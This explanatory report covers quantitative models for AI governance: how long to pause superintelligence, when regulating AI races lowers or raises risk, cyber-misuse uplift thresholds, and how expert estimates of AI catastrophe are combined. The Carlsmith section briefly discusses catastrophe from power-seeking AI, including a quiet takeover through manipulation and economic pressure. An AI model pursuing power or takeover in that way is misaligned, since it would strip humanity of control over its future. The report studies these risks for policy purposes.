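This kind of error is easy to make with pauses. For example, the risk in Bostrom's basic model could start at 20%, and safety work could lower it by only 2% a year for two years and then by 50% a year.

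| Delay | Life expectancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1,120 years |
| 1 year | 1,099 years |
| 2 years | 1,078 years |
| 4.5 years | 1,213 years |

The best delay is 4.5 years, but a program that starts at zero and tries slightly longer delays will miss it. Those short delays make things worse, so the program will return zero as the best delay. To find the 4.5-year delay, it has to try delays across the whole plausible range, as in the grid searches for breaking points described earlier.

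Bostrom's paper contains a simpler mistake. The commenter who calculated the effect of giving up 10% of life expectancy also recomputed the basic model's delays, and found that the paper gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year when the delay should be about 31.4. The entry for an 80% risk is also 14.3 years, which suggests an error because a higher risk must take longer to fall to the same level. Analysts can catch many such errors by checking that results change in the direction the model requires and recalculating a few by hand. Houlden's error would have been harder to spot that way, because a recommendation not to pause looks reasonable.

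### The delays proposed in 2026

Waiting also exposes people to other dangers, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which a safe superintelligence might help to prevent. Bostrom cites Damon Binder's 2021 model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, in which this background risk is the downside of delay. It builds up every year, whereas the risk of launching is one-off. In the model, it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

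If a successful launch ends the background risk, h, and the AI risk declines at the rate r, the breaking point is h/(h + r). This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, but h now includes only catastrophes that would destroy humanity, so it is much smaller than an ordinary death rate. The table assumes a starting AI risk of 20% and shows how the best delay depends on which losses from delay people count. The two background risks are illustrations.

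| Cost of waiting | Delay if risk falls 10% a year | Delay if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths at 2.5% a year (Bostrom's basic model) | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| Deaths at 0.75% a year | 11 years | 4.4 years |
| The same, with 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Extinction from other causes at 1% a year | 8 years | 3.8 years |
| Extinction from other causes at 0.1% a year | 29 years | 7.1 years |

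Proposals made in 2026 differ about as widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, which would be a 12-year delay if it would otherwise arrive in 2028. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has talked about "an extra year or two".

If safety progress is slow, a delay of about that length is best for someone who counts deaths at their current rate and does not discount the future. Someone whose only objection to waiting is the risk of extinction from other causes, and who thinks that risk is very low, should wait even longer. The best delay is closer to a year or two for people who are impatient for the better life that AI might bring. Many of the pauses in Bostrom's scenarios with changing rates of progress are also closer to that length.

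If safety work could halve the risk every year, 12 years would be too long in every row of the table. Supporters of a long delay therefore need to believe that safety progress will be fairly slow, or that the risk starts well above 20%. Slow progress supports a short delay only if waiting does a lot of harm, as in Bostrom's basic model. A delay also has to come when researchers can use it. If they can do most of the important work only on a nearly finished system, as Bostrom expects, ten years spent waiting for that system may reduce the risk less than one year spent testing it.

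## When does regulating an AI race lower risk, and when does it raise it?

In the models of pausing, a single decision-maker chooses the launch date, but in a race several developers choose how fast to go, and each reacts to its rivals and to government rules. The certification example reduces that reaction to one number, the displaced share. Race models derive the reaction from the developers' incentives. In some of them, a measure that would make every developer safer at its current speed raises the total risk because the developers respond by going faster.

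### Would fewer teams be safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the basic model that later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the "enmity" between teams if a rival wins without a disaster. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, while at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

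The number µ measures how far capability outweighs safety effort. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That is enough to overtake anyone if µ is 0.5, but it rarely changes the winner if µ is 10.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Giving up a little safety makes a team more likely to win, but it also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. At the balance between the two, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/A, up to the maximum of 1, where

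A = 1 + enmity × (n − 1)

and n is the number of teams. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster:

1 − nµ/[(n + 1)A] if µ is less than A

Aⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] if µ is at least A

With an enmity of 0.5, A is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five.

| µ | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 72% |
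| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 17% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

If a government merged five teams into two, the risk would fall when µ is below the breaking point of about 3.8 and rise when it is above. At any given capability, a team facing four rivals is more reckless than a team facing one. But the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two, and strong teams don't need to skimp on safety.

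This reversal depends on the assumption that losing teams can't cause a disaster. If any team's system could fail catastrophically and the teams chose the same safety levels as before, more teams would be worse at every value of µ. When µ is 4, for example, the risk would be 34% with two teams and 90% with five.

### Should rivals know how they compare?

If two teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between them. With an enmity of 0.5, disclosure lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when µ is 1, but raises it from 4.7% to 12% when µ is 4. The breaking point, above which disclosure raises the risk, is a µ of about 1.7. Teams that know they are close cut corners even if both are very capable, and when capabilities vary widely (a high µ), two close teams are more common than two weak ones. The risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capabilities.

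Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so the state with the higher score usually wins but not always. They call the strength of the link between score and winning "decisiveness". In their main example, with high enmity, disclosure lowers the risk when decisiveness is below 6 and raises it when decisiveness is above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 65% chance of winning.

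Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and suggest judging it by how certain researchers are about what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed and the race had become more dangerous. They also describe a case in which secrecy did harm. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, and built them quickly. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Other explanations also fit these cases, so they illustrate the model but don't test it.

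### When unsafe development pays

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when regulation would make the racers themselves better off. Two developers race for a large prize that takes a certain number of rounds to win, and sell intermediate products along the way. A safe developer pays a cost each round. An unsafe one avoids that cost and works v times as fast, but with probability p a disaster wipes out all its gains. It may also be caught in any round, and then earns nothing from that round's products. In a simulated population of 100, developers copy whichever conduct earns the most.

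In a short race the prize matters far more than sales. With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and a v of 1.5, these are the approximate payoffs per round, leaving out sales and the cost of safety:

| Developer's conduct | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 150(1 − p) | 75(1 − p) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 50 is more than 75(1 − p), which means

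p > 1 − 1/v

With a v of 1.5, this boundary is 33%. To find which conduct spreads, compare the payoffs against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe conduct earns 25 on average and unsafe conduct 112.5(1 − p), so safe conduct spreads if

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

or 78%. The two boundaries create three zones. If p is above 78%, developers choose safety without being told to. Between 33% and 78%, they choose unsafe development although they would all be better off if they were safe. At a p of 60%, for example, a rule that enforced safety would raise each developer's payoff from 30 to 50. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone in the race, and regulation backfires. At a p of 20%, the same rule would cut the payoff from 60 to 50.

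A 33% chance of disaster seems a lot to accept. Han and colleagues report that their results hold if the racers share the damage, but their payoffs leave out harm to people outside the race. If each disaster also harmed outsiders nine times as much as it harmed the developer, the lower boundary would fall from 33% to 3.3%. The upper boundary would stay at 78%, because the developers' own incentives would not change. Regulation would then be useful whenever the chance of disaster was between 3.3% and 78%.

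The model also assumes a large reward for speed. It divides the prize by the number of rounds, so finishing a third sooner makes the prize worth 50% more. If finishing that much sooner added only 5% to the prize's value, the lower boundary would be 4.8%. When more than two developers compete in a short race, the zone in which they voluntarily choose safety disappears, and the zone in which they need regulation grows.

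In a very long race, sales matter more than the prize, and Han and colleagues find that developers can be too cautious. Safety costs a developer half of its share of the sales, so unsafe development is better for the racers as long as the probability of disaster, p, is below about 50%. But if regulators catch unsafe conduct 10% of the time, a strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival spreads once p passes 25%. Between those values, Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking. This result depends heavily on a detail of the payoffs, which apply the disaster probability to developers who are always unsafe but not to those who become unsafe by copying a rival. If the copiers also faced disasters, their strategy would spread only once p passed about 50%, and the range where developers are too cautious would almost disappear.

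A regulator may not know which zone a race is in. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) compares punishing unsafe developers with rewarding safe ones, and concludes that rewards are the safer choice when the level of risk is unclear.

### When better safety technology raises the risk

In the models so far, each choice a developer makes carries a fixed level of danger. Safety research can change that level, and developers may respond by taking more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a technology in three stages. The technology is perfectly safe at the last stage. Before then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state at the second stage can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

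In one example, one state is at the second stage and the other at the first. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. The table shows what the states do as the most powerful version gets safer. The total risk is the probability that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the draft's inputs.

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Total risk |
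|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if they draw level | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most powerful version if they draw level | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have | 17% |
| 6% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have | 6.4% |

Research that lowered the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% would more than quadruple the total risk. The states change their behaviour when this risk falls to about 20%, and again at about 17%. Below 17%, both states are already as reckless as they can be, so any further reduction lowers the total risk. But in this example, even a fall to 6% would leave the total higher than it was at the start.

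A safety improvement therefore raises risk when rivals are still holding back and the improvement is big enough to end their restraint but too small to make up for it. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using their most powerful technology already, so safety research is more likely to help. The sudden jumps arise partly because the model gives states only a few options. Stafford and colleagues also assume that when several outcomes are stable, states settle on the safest.

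In a related model by Trager and others, companies can gradually trade safety for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies in this model usually cancel part of a safety improvement, and sometimes all of it, by taking more risk. Risk rises overall only under restrictive assumptions about who wins and how the improvement works, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Safety improvements always help when companies have reached the point where more performance is too expensive.

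Policies that favour one competitor can also lower risk in some conditions and raise it in others. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors. For states, Stafford and colleagues multiply enmity by the chance that the laggard's existing technology has a decisive effect, good or bad. When the result is high, the laggard gambles on the technology it has, and helping it catch up can lower the risk. When the result is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so helping it raises the risk. Export controls on chips, which keep a laggard behind, would have the opposite effects.

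### Limiting speed or requiring safety

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares rules for three AI labs during the period when AI progresses from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that slows down for another month lowers the risk of catastrophe for everyone, but it has to wait longer for its profits and may lose the market to a rival. It will accept the delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the period) by at least

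nr + κ(n − 1)π

Here n is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's values, this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. If one rule bound all the labs, no lab would fall behind the others, and a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

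| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Three labs race, and each must spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| Common speed limit, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common speed limit, with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 81% |

The safety requirement makes the labs race harder, but it still lowers the risk. Once the labs have moved all their computing power away from customers, they have no more to put into the race, which is the kind of limit Modeling Cooperation describes. More productive safety research also makes the labs speed up, which offsets between 26% and 34% of its benefit.

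In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk through extra safety work but would not slow the race.

If one lab slows down alone, its rivals may slow down or speed up. With n labs, the rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times the value each lab has whether or not it wins. For three labs, the breaking point is a ratio of 3, which is exactly the ratio in Gan's baseline, so the rivals there don't respond to a small slowdown. They do slow down in response to a large one, but the risk falls much less than under a rule that applies to every lab.

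The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then picks the value of κ that makes this split their best choice. No such value exists if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. The model is stronger evidence for ranking a speed limit above an audit than for any particular probability.

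### Agreements between states

A common speed limit for companies in several countries would need an agreement between governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives conditions under which a state would keep to a moratorium out of self-interest. If its rival keeps to the agreement, a state will too as long as the chance that a rushed system causes a catastrophe is at least

W × L × (1 − 1/k)/(1 + C)

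Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. L is the state's chance of losing if both sides behave alike, and k is how many times better its odds become if it races alone. Suppose W and C are both 1, k is 3, and the leading state has a 60% chance of winning. The leader will keep to the moratorium if the risk is at least 13%, but the laggard only if it is at least 20%. If a catastrophe is much worse (C = 9), these thresholds fall to 2.7% and 4%.

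The laggard has more to gain from cheating because it is more likely to lose otherwise. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among human players. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But people playing a simplified game may behave differently from governments whose own populations are at risk.

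How quickly states detect cheating may matter as much as how dangerous they think AI is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a state a payoff of 1 if both sides keep an agreement and 0 if a race ends in catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth 2 and losing is worth 0. With rapid detection, the first state to cheat has about a 50% chance of winning, so it can expect at most 1 from cheating, and any risk of catastrophe makes the agreement the better choice. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 90%, the agreement holds only if the risk of catastrophe is above 44%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds that two firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

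Cooperation can also increase the danger if it speeds up development. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) finds that sharing work between labs raises the expected damage unless the labs must pay a fee for the resulting acceleration. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a narrower exchange in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. When the prize is large, this pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could give states more time, and that cooperation would make them more likely to solve the safety problems in whatever time they have.

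## When does a model of AI-enabled attacks say that an AI system should be held back?

People can also cause harm by misusing AI systems. A criminal group might use one to break into company networks, for example, or to write more convincing scams. Before releasing a system, a developer or a regulator can estimate how much more harm attackers would do with it than without it. If the increase is too large, the developer should add safeguards or hold the system back.

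### From attacks to a release decision

For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

H = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The analyst calculates this twice, as H₀ without the AI system and H₁ with it. The ratio H₁/H₀ is the uplift, U. If T is the added harm per year that society will tolerate, the developer should hold the system back when H₁ − H₀ is greater than T. The breaking point for the uplift is therefore

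U* = 1 + T/H₀

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected harm per year | $20.0 million | $47.5 million | 2.4 |

Suppose the tolerance, also an invented figure, is $30 million a year. The breaking point is then an uplift of 2.5. This system adds $27.5 million of harm, so it falls narrowly within the tolerance and the developer can release it. If the chance of success with AI is 3.2% instead of 3%, the developer should hold it back.

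Because the formula multiplies its factors, a given percentage error has the same effect in any of them. Here a rise of just over 5% in any one of the with-AI values reverses the decision, and so does a rise of 1.3% in each of the four. The factors people know least about therefore deserve the most attention.

The breaking point also depends on how much harm attackers already do. With the same tolerance, the breaking point is 31 for a type of attack that costs $1 million a year, but only 1.03 for one that costs $1 billion. A system could therefore pass after making a rare crime ten times as costly, but fail after making a common one 5% more costly. If nobody can carry out the attack without AI, H₀ is zero and uplift can't be calculated, so the analyst has to compare H₁ with T directly.

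### Choosing the tolerance

One way to choose T is to estimate what people would lose if the developer held the system back. The net benefit of holding it back is then H₁ − H₀ − T, and the rule is the same kind of test as in the certification example.

A regulator can also set a fixed limit without weighing the benefits each time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A fixed limit is simpler to apply, but it can hold back a system whose benefits exceed its harms.

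The regulator also has to decide which measure of harm to limit. A limit on expected harm treats a guaranteed loss of $27.5 million the same as a 1% chance of losing $2.75 billion. A government mainly worried about catastrophes could instead limit the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year.

Murray and colleagues suggest four steps for applying a general limit to one type of attack. First, the analyst works out how the modelled attack relates to the wider category. Second, she converts the limit. If a regulator tolerates $300 million of added harm from all AI-enabled crime, and the modelled attack accounts for a tenth of that harm, T is $30 million. Third, she calculates how much harm the safeguards must prevent. A stronger system with an uplift of 5 would add $80 million of harm, so its safeguards would have to prevent at least 62.5% of that to stay within T. Fourth, she measures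 whether they do. A developer that publishes a system's weights can't rely on this step, because attackers can modify the system to remove the safeguards.

AI companies rarely set their thresholds this way. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the companies' cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the thresholds are yes-or-no tests of what a system can do, with no probabilities, and many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few include numbers. Magic, an AI start-up, uses a tenfold cut in the cost of certain serious attacks, and xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

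Jackson and colleagues also criticise companies for comparing new systems with earlier AI systems instead of with a world without AI. In the invented example, three successive systems that each raised harm by half would add $10 million, $15 million and $22.5 million. Each increase would be under a $30 million limit, but together they would add $47.5 million.

### SaferAI's nine models

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, applied the four-factor formula to nine types of cyber attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to the most capable state spies.

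Each model splits an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 categories, such as gaining entry, spreading through a network and removing data. A model includes a category only if failing at it would end the attack. Every step has to succeed, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the condition that the previous step succeeded. The models leave out partial successes, such as stealing only some of the data.

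The baseline figures come from crime statistics, past cases and expert review. In the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and a successful one does about $0.8 million of damage, so the expected harm is about $102 million a year. With a tolerance of $100 million in added harm a year, the breaking point would be an uplift of about 2. A better chance of success could multiply the harm by at most 16, because a probability can't exceed 1, but the number of attackers and the damage they do have no such limit.

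To check that reviewers were paying attention, SaferAI changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert and invented reasons for the new values. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about the baseline probabilities, but SaferAI tested only one reviewer this way, and estimating what AI would add is harder.

### From benchmark scores to harm

There is little data on how much damage attackers have done with AI's help, so SaferAI used two benchmarks as indirect evidence: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each benchmark, the researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five. They asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest one an AI system could do, and to estimate each factor in the model for attackers who had that system.

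The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round.

Nine human experts did this for the model of ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight models, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented cybersecurity experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. The benchmarks were also sometimes a poor match for the factors. For example, neither tests how well an AI system can deceive people, which is central to phishing.

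To combine the estimates, Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each one and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. If an expert is pessimistic about several factors, those pessimistic estimates are therefore used together. The simulation doesn't otherwise link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

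### What the simulations showed

"Current" AI in these models means the best benchmark results as of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 55% of the tasks in Cybench and OpenAI's o3 could do 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Newer systems have since replaced both. "Saturated" AI means a system that can do every task in both benchmarks.

Current AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine models, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Saturated AI raised it further. The increases followed no clear pattern by attackers' skill, so the results don't support the common claim that AI mainly helps beginners.

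The table gives the language model's estimates for ransomware against small businesses. Each range covers the middle 90% of the simulated values.

| | Current AI | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 4 to 58 | 5 to 64 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 to 588 | 72 to 712 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% to 15% | 1.3% to 18% |
| Harm per year | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

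The two ranges for harm overlap almost completely. If a regulator set a limit on total harm anywhere between $30 million and $1.7 billion a year, the limit would fall inside both ranges, and the regulator couldn't use the model to tell with much confidence whether either system was acceptable.

The human experts estimated much larger increases in harm for the same type of attack, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If the tolerance lies between the two sets of results, the decision depends on which estimates the developer uses.

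The language model sometimes also estimated less harm for an AI system that could do harder tasks. The estimated harm can then cross the tolerance more than once as the benchmark score rises, so there may be no single score above which the developer should hold a system back.

For large companies facing ransomware and for state espionage, current AI appeared to lower the harm. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues think part of the fall comes from how it gave its ranges. For quantities, the average of the fitted distribution is

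(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

If the baseline estimate for the number of groups is 10, with a range of 5 to 45, the average is 15. If the estimate with AI is also 10 but the range is 5 to 15, the average is 10. The expected harm falls by a third even though the estimate is still 10 groups, and an error of that size could easily reverse a release decision.

No single factor dominated the results. Murray and colleagues divided the uplift among the factors by comparing the logarithms of each factor's multiple. In the invented example, this method would attribute 47% of the uplift to the chance of success, 21% each to the number of groups and the number of their attempts, and 11% to damage. In SaferAI's models, the leading factor varied with the type of attack but was never the number of attempts. Among the attack steps, AI helped most with gaining entry, running malicious code and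 doing the final damage. All four factors also contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty about total harm, according to Borgonovo's measure.

These rankings concern harm, and the study sets no tolerance for it and tests no release decision. Murray and colleagues advise against basing such decisions on the exact numbers. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions raise the estimated harm. But Murray and colleagues warn in the methodology paper that the method probably underestimates total harm when a few extreme attacks cause most of it.

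### A measured range that includes harm and no harm

A randomised trial can measure uplift directly instead of relying on experts. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published one with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

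Suppose a similar range applied to the chance of success in the invented example, with the other factors unchanged. At the low end, AI would reduce harm by $5.2 million a year. At 1.4, it would add $8 million, which is within the $30 million limit. At the high end, it would add $32.4 million, which exceeds the limit.

The decision then depends on which rule the developer uses. If the logarithm of the uplift follows a bell curve, there is about a 15% chance that AI doesn't help and a 3% to 4% chance that the uplift exceeds the breaking point of 2.5. The expected added harm is only about $9 million, so a developer with a limit on expected harm could release the system, but one that had to be 99% sure of staying below $30 million would have to hold it back.

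The overall uplift also depends on the number of steps. If an attack needed three such tasks and AI multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.4, the overall uplift would be 2.7, which is above the breaking point. The completion rates in the trial show no sign of such a gain, but too few people finished to rule it out. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.

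The trial tested models from mid-2025. Newer models may help novices more, so its results aren't enough to decide whether to release a system built in 2026. SaferAI chose benchmarks over trials partly because developers can run a benchmark cheaply on every new system. But someone still has to estimate what a benchmark score means for real attacks.

### Thresholds from a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to set the threshold itself. The analyst starts with a written description of intolerable risk, such as AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, and breaks it into measurable variables. The root variables, which have no causes in the diagram, might include what AI systems can do and who has access to them. The analyst then varies the root probabilities to see how far each can move before the risk becomes intolerable. This can produce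 a final limit and earlier warning levels.

Here is a small version with invented numbers. Let x be the probability that criminals can get an AI system that writes phishing messages as well as an expert. The chance of intolerable damage is 30% if they can and 5% if they can't. The overall chance is therefore 0.05 + 0.25x, a straight line like the other Bayesian network functions without evidence. If the government tolerates a chance of 15%, the threshold for x is 0.40. A warning level of 10% puts the warning threshold at 0.20. If better email filters cut the 30% to 20%, the threshold for the 15% limit rises to 0.67. A level of AI capability that is intolerable with weak defences may therefore be acceptable with stronger ones.

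In their case study of phishing, Jackson and colleagues group AI's effects into realistic content, better targeting and automation, and also look for a rise in volume. They match each with evidence that could inform the network, such as capability tests, threat intelligence and historical data. One variable, the increase in phishing that AI causes, has four possible levels.

The evidence they collected shows why these probabilities are hard to set. In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing, an uplift of 4.5. But human experts did about as well as the AI system, so its uplift for attackers who already have such experts would be about 1, though it might save them time. Victims may also click but then refuse to enter a password or send money, so a click doesn't always lead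 to a loss.

An industry group recorded about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. Some of that growth could have happened without AI, particularly before ChatGPT. To estimate AI's effect, the analyst needs to know how many attacks there would have been without it, which the trend alone can't show.

Jackson and colleagues do not claim to have found a definitive threshold. They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts disagree about how severe the threats are, and that security companies may exaggerate them in their reports to sell products. Somebody also has to update the network as attackers and defenders change their methods. Even a perfect network could only estimate the chance of a given amount of damage. Society has to decide how much damage is intolerable, and the people at risk may have little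 say in that decision.

### What the EU's Code of Practice leaves open

Under the Code of Practice for its AI Act, the European Union already expects signatories that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to do this kind of modelling for systemic risks, using "state of the art" methods. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Code doesn't define those methods, and researchers don't agree on what they are.

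That paper, published in September 2026, grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, and its authors include people behind both the SaferAI models and the Berkeley proposal. Jackson and colleagues point out that the nuclear and aerospace industries could build reliable risk models because engineers could specify in advance how a reactor or an aircraft might fail. A general-purpose AI system has far more possible uses and can make mistakes that are hard to notice. They sort the unsolved problems into five areas: how to structure the models, how much they should cover, how to combine evidence, how to validate and update the models, and who should be responsible for them. They aim to clarify these questions rather than answer them.

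Without agreed methods, two developers could both claim to use the state of the art and reach opposite decisions about the same system. One might consult human experts and measure the system's added harm against a world without AI. The other might use a language model's estimates and measure against its own previous release, which would make the added harm look much smaller.

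## Can anyone say which side of a breaking point we are on?

A breaking point helps a government only if someone can tell which side of it the true value is on. In the certification example, the rule is worth its cost when the baseline risk P is above about 2.9%. Estimates of existential risk from AI range from about 0.1% to more than 35%, so people who disagree about the risk will often have estimates on opposite sides of 2.9%.

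### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for his six premises. In 2023 the MTAIR project put their answers into a numerical version of his model that anyone could run in a web browser. The reviewers' median probability of catastrophe was 9.15%, about three times the breaking point, so at least half of those with an overall probability should support the certification rule. A few reviewers have no overall probability because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the question.

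The project also turned the spread of opinion into a probability distribution. For each premise, it converted the answers to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fitted a bell curve to them. It then repeatedly drew a random value for each of the six premises and multiplied them. Half of the results were below 1%, and about 10% were above 15%. A smooth curve through these figures puts roughly 30% of the results above the breaking point.

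So the median reviewer supports the rule, but most simulated reviewers oppose it. The simulation draws an answer for each premise separately, so each simulated reviewer has six chances of getting a very low answer, and one is enough to make the product tiny. A real reviewer who is optimistic about one premise is probably optimistic about several, so the low answers tend to come from the same people. The project acknowledged that the estimates are probably correlated but left this out of the model.

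It also left out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power. At a workshop on the model, participants said that the premise about a trillion dollars of damage doesn't fit a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. They also pointed out that even if alignment is hard, some developers might succeed at it, and their systems might help defend against the others. That makes the later premises difficult to estimate.

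The model lets users who distrust the whole argument give some weight to an "outside view", an estimate based on how similar predictions, such as past warnings of extinction, have turned out. The workshop participants suggested weighting the outside view and Carlsmith's argument equally. If the outside view gives a risk of 0.5%, averaging it with the argument's 9.15% gives 4.8%. The combined estimate stays above the breaking point as long as Carlsmith's argument gets more than about 27% of the weight.

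### The typical estimate and the average estimate

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is an earlier essay by the health economist who added time to Carlsmith's model. He surveyed 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming somebody builds artificial general intelligence.

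He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilisations. In each of 5,000 simulations, his program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of six questions and multiplied the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%. His headline figure, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%. The simple average of the same results was about 9.7%.

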